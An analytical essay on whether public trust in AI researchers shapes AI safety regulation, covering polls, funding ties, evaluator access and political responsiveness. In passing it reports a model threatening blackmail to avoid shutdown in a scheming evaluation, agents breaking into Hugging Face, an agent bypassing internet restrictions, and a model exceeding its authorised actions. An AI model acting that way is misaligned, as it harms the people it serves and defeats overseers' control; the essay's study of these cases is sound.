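The scientists who commented on genetically modified food were mostly reassuring, so people who stopped believing them had more reason to want strict rules. But many AI researchers are warning of danger. If a voter thinks an evaluator is exaggerating when she reports that a model can plan a cyberattack, he has less reason to want a law against releasing that model. Woods's cases are therefore good evidence about what happens when people doubt reassurances, but provide little evidence about the effects of doubting warnings.

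The September polls may partly reflect trust in AI developers. Earlier that month, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. Developers were also calling for a slowdown, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news. Some respondents who wanted a slowdown had presumably heard these warnings and believed them.

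Supporters of the backlash view can reply that the demand for rules is older than these warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The previous August, 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

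Some of people's reasons for wanting rules don't depend on what researchers say. Woods mentions fears about jobs and surveillance, and lawsuits from bereaved parents who blame AI products for their children's deaths. A father who reads about such a lawsuit can conclude that chatbots should be safer for teenagers without hearing it from a researcher.

This reply is convincing for harms that people can see for themselves, but less so for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because the public would know little about it without the researchers. To settle the matter, a pollster would have to compare support for a particular rule among people who trust AI researchers and people who don't, ideally before and after a scandal involving researchers.

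### From a poll to a law

A senator who votes for AI safety standards may lose donors or anger her party's leaders, while someone who supports those standards in a poll risks nothing. When Reuters/Ipsos published its results, President Trump backed fast development and the House of Representatives was on recess until November, so The Straits Times saw little chance of quick federal action. Voters may also agree on caution but not on who should be in charge, as a Fox News poll found.

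Aghion and colleagues offer some evidence that public demand for regulation affects the law. Across about 20 countries, those where more people wanted the government to control wages also had more rigid employment laws. This is again a correlation, and people may have grown used to the laws they had. Supporters of the argument can also point to Germany, where a disaster turned public opposition into policy. By this reasoning, American opinion on AI could have little effect on policy for years and then matter a great deal in the month after a serious accident.

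Even then, the companies would get a second chance to influence the rules when regulators work out the technical details, in committees much like the Dutch one. Voters may follow a fight over whether to pass an AI safety law, but few will follow those details, so developers can settle them with little public attention even after a prominent campaign.

### Rules written without trusted experts

A public that distrusts researchers may also get strict rules aimed at the wrong things. A legislator can understand a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines, but she needs a specialist to tell her how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities from its evaluators. If being seen to take a researcher's advice would hurt her politically, she may require the disclosure and leave out the testing, even if the testing protects against a much worse outcome.

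The evidence that voters would push a legislator this way is mixed. JUST Capital asked Americans who supported a pause in AI development what they most wanted it to address. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, but 20% named AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, and 23% had no specific concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. People who misuse AI could also cause a catastrophe, so this result doesn't mean that most voters care only about small harms. But a legislator can know that voters fear a catastrophe without knowing which precautions would prevent one.

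People who hold the backlash view can answer that crude rules may still be better than none, much as voters in Aghion and colleagues' model prefer a corrupt regulator to an unregulated market. But the comparison holds only if the crude rules reduce the harm in question. A labelling law does not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, and it may let legislators claim they have dealt with AI.

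They can also answer that the public wants *independent* standards, so a government could hire its own specialists. Woods instead suggests that technology companies should help policymakers design and carry out effective regulation. She thinks this would build trust, and the companies do have knowledge that regulators need. But it would also give developers seats on the committees where, on Culpepper's evidence, business does best. The public would then need people outside the companies whom it trusted to say whether the rules were any good.

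## The case against deferring to AI researchers

Two groups of critics think that officials and voters defer too much to AI researchers on safety rules. One group argues that researchers depend on AI developers for money, jobs and access, so they can't judge those companies freely. The other, which includes President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, argues that warnings about AI help established developers by justifying rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. If either group is right, a fall in trust might lead to better safety decisions.

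The two complaints imply opposite errors. Researchers who fear losing a developer's support would tend to understate the dangers of its products, whereas a company that uses fear to win favourable rules would overstate them. So someone who is sure researchers are biased still has to work out in which direction.

### How much the field depends on developers

Companies build almost all of the leading models, but universities still write most of the papers. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026):

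| Measure | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 91.6% | 1.1% |
| Jobs taken by new AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |
| AI papers with a known affiliation, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |

The first row relies on a list that the non-profit Epoch AI compiles by hand, so it isn't a complete count. But the gap is large, with 87 models from companies and one from a university. Developers also kept the training code for most of these models private, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce the work or check safety claims.

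The number of new AI PhDs joining companies has at least stopped growing. New AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia. Industry also produced only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. That drop could mean that academics are catching up, or that companies have stopped publishing their best work.

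So most people who publish on AI don't work for a developer, and the first complaint depends heavily on who pays for their research. The funding figures are older. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Papers with Big Tech funding attracted more citations and were more insular in what they cited. That shows influence but not bias, since rich companies may fund the best researchers.

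### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known version of the complaint, compares technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, after news about lung cancer began to hurt sales, the cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They then set up a council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists.

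Much of this money paid for good science, but most of it went to work that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, but funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. The companies could present the grants as proof of their good intentions. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had taken the money.

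A funder can distort a field by choosing which questions get answered, without asking anyone to lie. Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies can do the same, even unintentionally, because academics who need grants will propose projects that the companies are likely to approve. They also looked at workshops on ethics and fairness held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Only one had no organiser from a big technology company, and it featured four heads of AI from large banks.

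"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding could be traced, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award directly from a big technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 with traceable histories had some financial tie to such a company.

These percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of those professors had received direct funding, the 52% would fall to 29%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73%. A "tie" could also be a student internship many years earlier, and the companies included Intel, Samsung and Uber as well as AI developers. The figures also don't suggest that companies singled out their potential critics for grants, since about 58% of the professors who wrote on ethics had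 received direct funding, the same as among AI professors in general.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite universities can't represent the whole field. They also don't claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research, since cigarette makers' intentions were revealed only by documents from lawsuits, and no similar documents exist for AI. They admit they chose tobacco as the comparison partly because readers already react badly to it. The comparison shows how money could distort AI research, but not how much it has done so.

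Evidence about how companies review their researchers' work is more direct but rests on a few people's accounts. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and the company required them to consult policy and public relations staff about some topics. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively free of commercial pressure, though he suspects that staying free of it has become harder.

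If such review is common, the research companies publish makes AI look safer than their own staff believe it is. A warning that passes the review would then deserve more attention, unless the company had its own reasons to publish it.

### What most AI researchers worry about

The public may also be hearing from the wrong researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate. To find out what other researchers thought, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 of the replies and believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

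Researchers were much more optimistic than the public. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in an earlier survey of the British public. But both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, such as human extinction, when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about what people will do with it. The warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September 2026 gave a very different impression.

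The 3% figure is easy to misread, though. The question asked for one worry, not a probability, so a researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction might still have answered "criminals". The team also counted several related answers separately, including alignment and control problems (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, which is still a minority but more than three times the original figure.

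The survey also has ordinary weaknesses. The response rate was 7.6%, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and the questionnaire was only in English. The answers are more than two years old, and models have improved so much since then that researchers may have changed their minds.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle who is right. Many respondents work on topics such as computer vision and may know little about whether a model can hide its abilities from its testers. A small group of specialists could be right about a danger that most of the field ignores, or its members could have persuaded one another of something false. The survey is a good reason not to assume that two or three famous people speak for the field, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong.

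The survey also gives the first group of critics some support from within the field. Most respondents were concerned that industry had too much control over research priorities. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, although companies may have hired people who were already optimistic about it.

### The charge that warnings are a capture strategy

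On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks called mass unemployment and loss of control "legitimate things to worry about" but said Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2025, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a new body to test models before release. He attributed the proposal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, and called the body a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues.

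After Anthropic sold shares to the public, Wilcox (2026) made a similar case in an opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*. He argued that a company that sells access to closed models benefits from suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He also objected to Anthropic's campaign to limit exports of advanced chips to China.

Safety rules could hurt large developers' smaller rivals because many of the costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose outside testing costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up with sales of $50 million. The larger company could support the rule in public and easily pay for the testing, while the cost could force the start-up out of the market.

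Amodei answered the charge in a public statement in October 2025. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The start-up in the example would therefore pay nothing.

This is a good answer for start-ups that train their own models, but it is less helpful to a company just above the threshold. A company with sales of $600 million would spend 1.7% of its revenue on testing, more than 80 times the share that the largest developer pays.

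Start-ups that build on other companies' models could also suffer from rules that don't apply to them directly. In July 2026, Sacks objected to efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). American companies such as Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on one of these models, and he thought the label would scare others away. If it did, Anthropic would benefit at its rivals' expense, but that doesn't show that the accusation of theft is false or that Anthropic made it for this reason.

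A slowdown would have less predictable effects. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that slower development could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but also give its rivals a chance to catch up. Asking for a slowdown would therefore be a strange risk for a company that only wanted to protect its lead.

In September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", Sacks posted his own test of their sincerity. He wrote that their companies were the frontier, so they should go ahead and slow down: "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted the post, in which he also said that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail.

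The obvious reply is that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. Sacks accepts this reasoning about China, which he says "will race ahead" if American companies pause. He could answer that Anthropic and OpenAI have a large enough lead to slow down safely, at least if they do it together. But they would then have to trust each other, and their lead would have to last.

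Sacks has shown that Anthropic could profit from some of the rules it supports. This is a good reason to check its claims about those rules, but the claims could still be true. Sacks hasn't shown regulatory capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require proof of intent and of harm to the public interest.

The charge is also mostly about developers. A professor who owns no shares in Anthropic gains nothing when its rivals pay more for testing. Sacks tries to widen the charge by pointing to personal ties. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, was "orchestrated". Wilcox adds that a communications firm had sought interviews for Coxon. That suggests someone planned the publicity, but people who sincerely want to draw attention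 to a danger also hire publicists.

### How a lay person could choose between experts

A voter who hears all this has to decide whom to believe without being able to repeat anyone's experiments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five things that a lay person can look at when experts disagree:

- the arguments that the experts give for their views and against each other's
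- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A dispute arose in 2025 over "scheming evaluations", which test whether AI models will deceive or harm people in pursuit of a goal. In the best-known case, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In a July report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised many such studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating their results.

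A lay person can follow the main disagreement over the blackmail study. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said his team had set out to make a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". If a model tried to email the chief executive instead of using blackmail, for example, they told it he was on a plane. The study shows what a model may do when it has few other options, but not how often it would do so in normal use. Its defenders mostly accept this and say they wanted to reveal what was possible.

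The critics had support from researchers at Cambridge and Google DeepMind. But Goldman warned that additional experts add little support for a view if they would have agreed with it whatever the evidence was. This is a particular problem for the defenders, because a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers that claim to find rogue behaviour.

Credentials are little help, since people on both sides have respectable jobs. Safety researchers also publish much of their work online without formal peer review, so a lay person can't use a journal's approval as a guide.

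Everyone in this debate has interests. Anthropic sells AI models, the critic at Google DeepMind works for a competitor, and Sacks, who cited the AISI report to dismiss the tests, was working for an administration that opposed strict regulation. AISI has no product to sell, but it needs developers to cooperate. People also interpret the evidence to suit their arguments. Sacks dismissed the blackmail result as a product of steering, while Wilcox used a similar result to argue that Anthropic's own products are dangerous.

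Goldman thought track records were especially useful, because a lay person can sometimes check a prediction later even if she couldn't have made it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, during a cybersecurity test. People who had warned that models would take harmful actions nobody had asked for were right. But the agents were already doing a hacking exercise, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would blackmail its user.

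A careful voter would probably agree with the critics about what the 2025 tests proved, but take the general danger more seriously than she did before the break-in. Reaching this view is more useful than picking a side, but it takes a lot of reading that few voters will do.

### Disclosing who paid

Some critics would rather make claims easier to check than ask people to choose whom to trust. The easiest way is to require researchers to disclose their funding, and a case involving OpenAI shows why disclosure matters.

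In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark on which no earlier model had managed more than 2%. Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a contract had kept Epoch AI from saying so earlier. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. The score may have been honest, but people who read the announcement didn't know they had a reason to question it.

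Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and its *Funders* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Disclosure can also cover non-cash gifts. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that OpenAI gave it access to products worth about $120,000.

Voluntary disclosure misses many ties to industry, at least in the neighbouring field of social media research. Half of the high-profile papers in that field had industry ties that outsiders could find, but only one in five disclosed any, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). If the ties of reviewers and editors also count, only about one paper in five was likely to have been independent of industry at every stage. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025)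 suggests that journals audit old papers for undisclosed interests and that reporters routinely ask scientists about industry money.

Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure isn't enough, because it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They favour cutting most of the financial ties between companies and academics. But they admit that critical research on a company's systems is nearly impossible without the company's permission. An academic who refused all contact with developers would be free to criticise their models but would know much less about them. Disclosure may also make people trust an honest researcher less.

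### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

Outside evaluators could test a developer's claims directly. The most prominent is METR, the non-profit that Sacks accuses of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". It depends mainly on donations and raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Its donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and several funds linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that spends heavily on reducing risks from AI.

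METR says that it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a large amount of free access to their models, which it needs for its tests. So Sacks is wrong if he means that Anthropic pays METR's salaries, but he is right that METR and Anthropic are close, since some of METR's staff used to work for developers.

An evaluator's donors could also push it in the opposite direction from the one the tobacco comparison suggests. People who give money because they fear a catastrophe may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding no danger.

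Access is a bigger problem than money, because the developer decides whether to grant it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, for example, asks people not to say that METR "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work. METR's staff had worked under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and no one had promised that the results would affect the release.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much better terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain details, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified,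 which makes it harder for Anthropic to use removals to hide bad news.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, still need its permission to publish. A month earlier, Anthropic had refused to let AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. When a developer can choose its evaluators, those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, even if the developer never threatens them.

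Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of inspectors with decades of practice, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

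Six people with full access can find problems that sixty outsiders would miss, but they will have to leave a lot unread. More importantly, bank inspectors are there by law, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Laws requiring audits could change this, and having several evaluators with different donors would make it harder for any one funder or company to shape the results.

People would still have to trust the evaluators, which is consistent with Hardwig's argument about experts who rely on experts. But trusting METR to report what it saw on Anthropic's computers requires much less trust than relying on Anthropic to police itself. People could also compare METR's reports with those of other evaluators and with what happened after the model's release.

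### Letting the public weigh the risks

Evaluators can measure risks, but how much risk to accept is a value judgment. O'Donovan and colleagues call for more public dialogue on such questions. One way is to bring together randomly chosen citizens, let them question experts who disagree, and ask the citizens for recommendations.

Researchers and the public share some fears, which suggests that such a group would have something to discuss. Its members might also be better informed than poll respondents, who can rarely ask an expert what a pause in AI development would involve. But whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers could steer the discussion, so an event funded by a developer would raise the same doubts as a benchmark funded by one.

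AI researchers don't seem to demand a larger role for the public. Only 0.1% of the answers about their greatest worry mentioned a lack of public participation. Legislators and companies could also ignore a citizens' group, even if it had weighed the evidence carefully.

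## The case that public trust has little effect on who decides

The public's opinion of AI researchers may not affect safety decisions, although the arguments so far assume that it does. Legislators could listen mainly to wealthy people and organised interests, and a developer deciding whether to release a model may worry mainly about its competitors. If so, the same people would make much the same decisions even if trust in researchers halved or doubled.

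This is easier to test for laws than for companies, because political scientists have long compared what American voters want with what they get.

### Whose preferences predict US policy

The best-known comparison is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They checked whether the government made the change within four years.

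They also measured the balance of powerful interest groups on each issue as ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1). *F* is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and *O* is the same count for opponents. Because of the logarithms, a second group on one side changes the measure more than an eleventh does.

Taken separately, the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups all predicted policy. But when Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while affluent citizens had 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. The model gives these chances that a proposed change becomes policy, if the other two groups are neutral:

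| Whose position varies | Mostly opposed | Mostly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Each business group had about as much influence as each mass-membership group, such as a union, but business groups had more influence in total because about twice as many of them took part in a typical dispute. This matters for AI because industry has hired most of the lobbyists.

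Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get the policies they want. This can happen even if policymakers ignore them, because affluent citizens often want the same things. But even when at least 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, so the 86% support among Americans for independent AI safety standards is not a strong reason to expect a law.

### How far the critics cut the finding down

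Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6% of them. Of the 185 questions on which they disagreed, the affluent won 98 and the middle won 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The affluent did have an advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the affluent wanted and the middle class opposed, but only 26% of the changes that the middle class wanted and the affluent opposed. The affluent's wins went beyond conservative economic policies and included wider access to the French abortion pill, which the middle class opposed.

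The other criticism is that when two groups nearly always agree, it is hard to tell which of them the government is following. The two groups' preferences correlated at 0.94 across the questions, which Gilens and Page reduced to 0.78 by correcting for survey errors that affected both groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the result is sensitive to the size of this correction, which he thinks is almost certainly too large.

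Enns also doubts that people at the 90th income percentile can stand in for an elite. In 2022, that percentile was a family income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page argue that if even this group has influence, the truly rich must have more. Enns agrees that the superrich probably have too much influence, but he doesn't think these data can show it.

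He doesn't claim to have proved that the government treats everyone equally. When he simulated a country whose government responded only to the affluent, his improved method still made the poor look influential. He therefore compared the whole public with interest groups instead of separating income groups. Policy followed both, and the public's coefficient (3.11) was larger than that of business groups (2.37), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

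Other research is divided. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* compares 25 studies. Most found that policy favours people with higher incomes, but the results vary widely. Another review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, concludes that this advantage is limited even when income groups want different things, and that party politics explains it better than wealth does.

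Organised business probably influences policy, but the evidence that voters have no influence is weak. Gilens and Page's model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Their data end in 2002, before super PACs existed, and cover only issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. If Culpepper is right about salience, business should have more power over obscure questions, such as how many tests an AI model must pass.

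None of these studies measured trust. They bear on AI researchers only because a researcher who persuades voters still needs the voters to matter.

### What congressional staff think voters want

Legislators can't follow public opinion if they don't know what it is. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional aides in August 2016 and asked what share of people in their state or district supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide and repeal of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law. They compared the aides' guesses with estimates from large public surveys.

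More than 80% of the aides said that constituents' views were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. But 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

Aides with more experience in Congress were no better at guessing voters' opinions, and aides whose bosses faced close elections generally weren't either. On background checks, Republican aides did worse when their bosses held safer seats, but even those who expected their boss to win by only two points were off by about 43 points. Aides also tended to assume that voters agreed with them.

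The errors were larger among aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions, environmental organisations and other membership groups. They were also larger among aides whose bosses got a bigger share of their campaign money from the affected industries. This doesn't prove that lobbyists misled anyone, since an aide who already misjudges her district may prefer to meet business groups. Most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of business from that of ideology.

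They tried to get closer to cause and effect with two experiments. In the first, aides read a list of statements about who might have given them a new perspective on a policy, and said only how many were true of them. Half the aides saw four statements, and the other half saw a fifth about a group that had given money to their boss. This let aides admit to something embarrassing without revealing which statements were true of them.

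The average count was 2.84 with the short list and 3.30 with the long one, which suggests that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. But the standard error was 27 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost all of them. Aides who gained a new perspective also may not have changed their minds.

In the second experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. They were more likely to see the letters as representative of their constituents when they came from businesses than when they came from ordinary constituents.

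Only 101 aides took part, a response rate of 9.6%, but they resembled senior staff in general except that more of them were Democrats. If aides misjudge voters this badly on gun control, which Congress has argued about for decades, they are unlikely to notice a modest fall in trust in the people who test AI models.

A lobbyist could tell an aide that voters in the district think AI researchers are alarmists, and the aide might believe it because they would have no quick way to check. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that offices also ask interested groups for their opinions, so what they hear depends on whom they ask. Researchers could therefore lose influence because officials think the public distrusts them, even if it doesn't.

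### Who decides inside a developer

A developer can change its own safety rules without putting them to a vote. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

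Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, though it makes some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

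The reason it gives is a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for everyone. If one developer paused and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

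This reasoning may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Outsiders had no say in whether to accept it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

The policy's introduction doesn't give public opinion as a reason, but politics was a factor. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company as saying that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". This argument would have been weaker if voters had made AI safety an election issue by then.

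OpenAI, by contrast, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed the pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards.

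The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI made these decisions itself, and the reported reasons concerned its models' behaviour, not public opinion. Competition doesn't determine every decision either, since OpenAI stopped work while its rivals carried on. Researchers may have had a lot of influence, because somebody had to run the tests and explain the results. But they needed only their managers' trust, and managers could examine the evidence themselves.

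### Employees who are hard to replace

Employees can also put pressure on managers by threatening to leave. In July 2026, AI company employees set out their concerns in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Ignoring a letter from fifty professors may bring a chief executive some bad press, but he could lose months of work if he ignores fifty of his own senior engineers and they resign, even if the public has never heard of them.

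This kind of influence depends on how many people would actually leave, how long it would take to replace them and whether they act together. Managers know that signing a letter is much easier than resigning. Those who leave might also continue the same work at a rival. The threat to leave is therefore more serious if staff at several companies make it together. It would weaken if AI systems learned to do more of the engineers' work.

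Two months after the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". The similar wording suggests that the letter may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month as the letter and could have changed their minds on its own. A better sign of employees' power would be a company that changed its plans after key staff threatened to resign, while rivals that had seen the same incidents kept theirs.

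### What companies and politicians expect to get away with

The best reply to these arguments is that public anger affects decisions mainly because decision-makers anticipate it. An executive may drop a risky release because she expects an outcry, and a senator may refuse to sponsor a bill that protects developers from lawsuits because he expects his opponent to use it against him in advertisements. Neither decision would leave much evidence, since the release and the bill would never appear.

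Companies also have little reason to admit that they gave in to pressure, since acting on test results sounds more responsible than acting out of fear of bad press. OpenAI's stated reasons don't mention public opinion, but that is weak evidence that it played no part. The Associated Press reported that the September pause came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had probed government sites. That timing is consistent with concern about the company's reputation, but the incidents would also have alarmed its safety staff.

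Gilens and Page considered a version of this reply, in which officials avoid harming people who might otherwise organise against them. They found no sign that this caution brought policy closer to what average citizens wanted. But that conclusion depends on their estimate that citizens have almost no influence, which Enns disputes.

Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the matter:

- **Internal records:** emails or board minutes, written before a decision, in which executives discuss polls, hearings or press coverage.
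- **Secret and public incidents:** a comparison of how a developer responds to similar failures when outsiders know about them and when they don't. Evaluators embedded in the company might see both.
- **Experiments with legislators:** researchers could give randomly chosen congressional offices accurate polling on AI safety rules from their own districts, then see whether those offices sponsored more bills.

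Even if this evidence showed that public anger works, it wouldn't show that trust in researchers matters. People can be furious with OpenAI after a break-in without trusting anyone who studies AI. To detect the effect of trust, someone would have to compare how companies respond to similar warnings from researchers the public trusts and researchers it doesn't.

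## Whether trust in AI researchers has fallen

The best American ratings don't show a fall in public trust in AI scientists, although the claim that distrust of researchers strengthens lobbyists assumes one. AI scientists already scored poorly for trustworthiness in early 2024, and their score was almost the same a year later. But these ratings don't separate professors from company engineers, and they end well before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

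### Ratings of AI scientists in 2024 and 2025

Walter and colleagues surveyed a panel that a research firm had recruited to represent American adults. Panel members rated climate scientists in November 2023, then AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents, and each person rated only one kind of scientist at a time.

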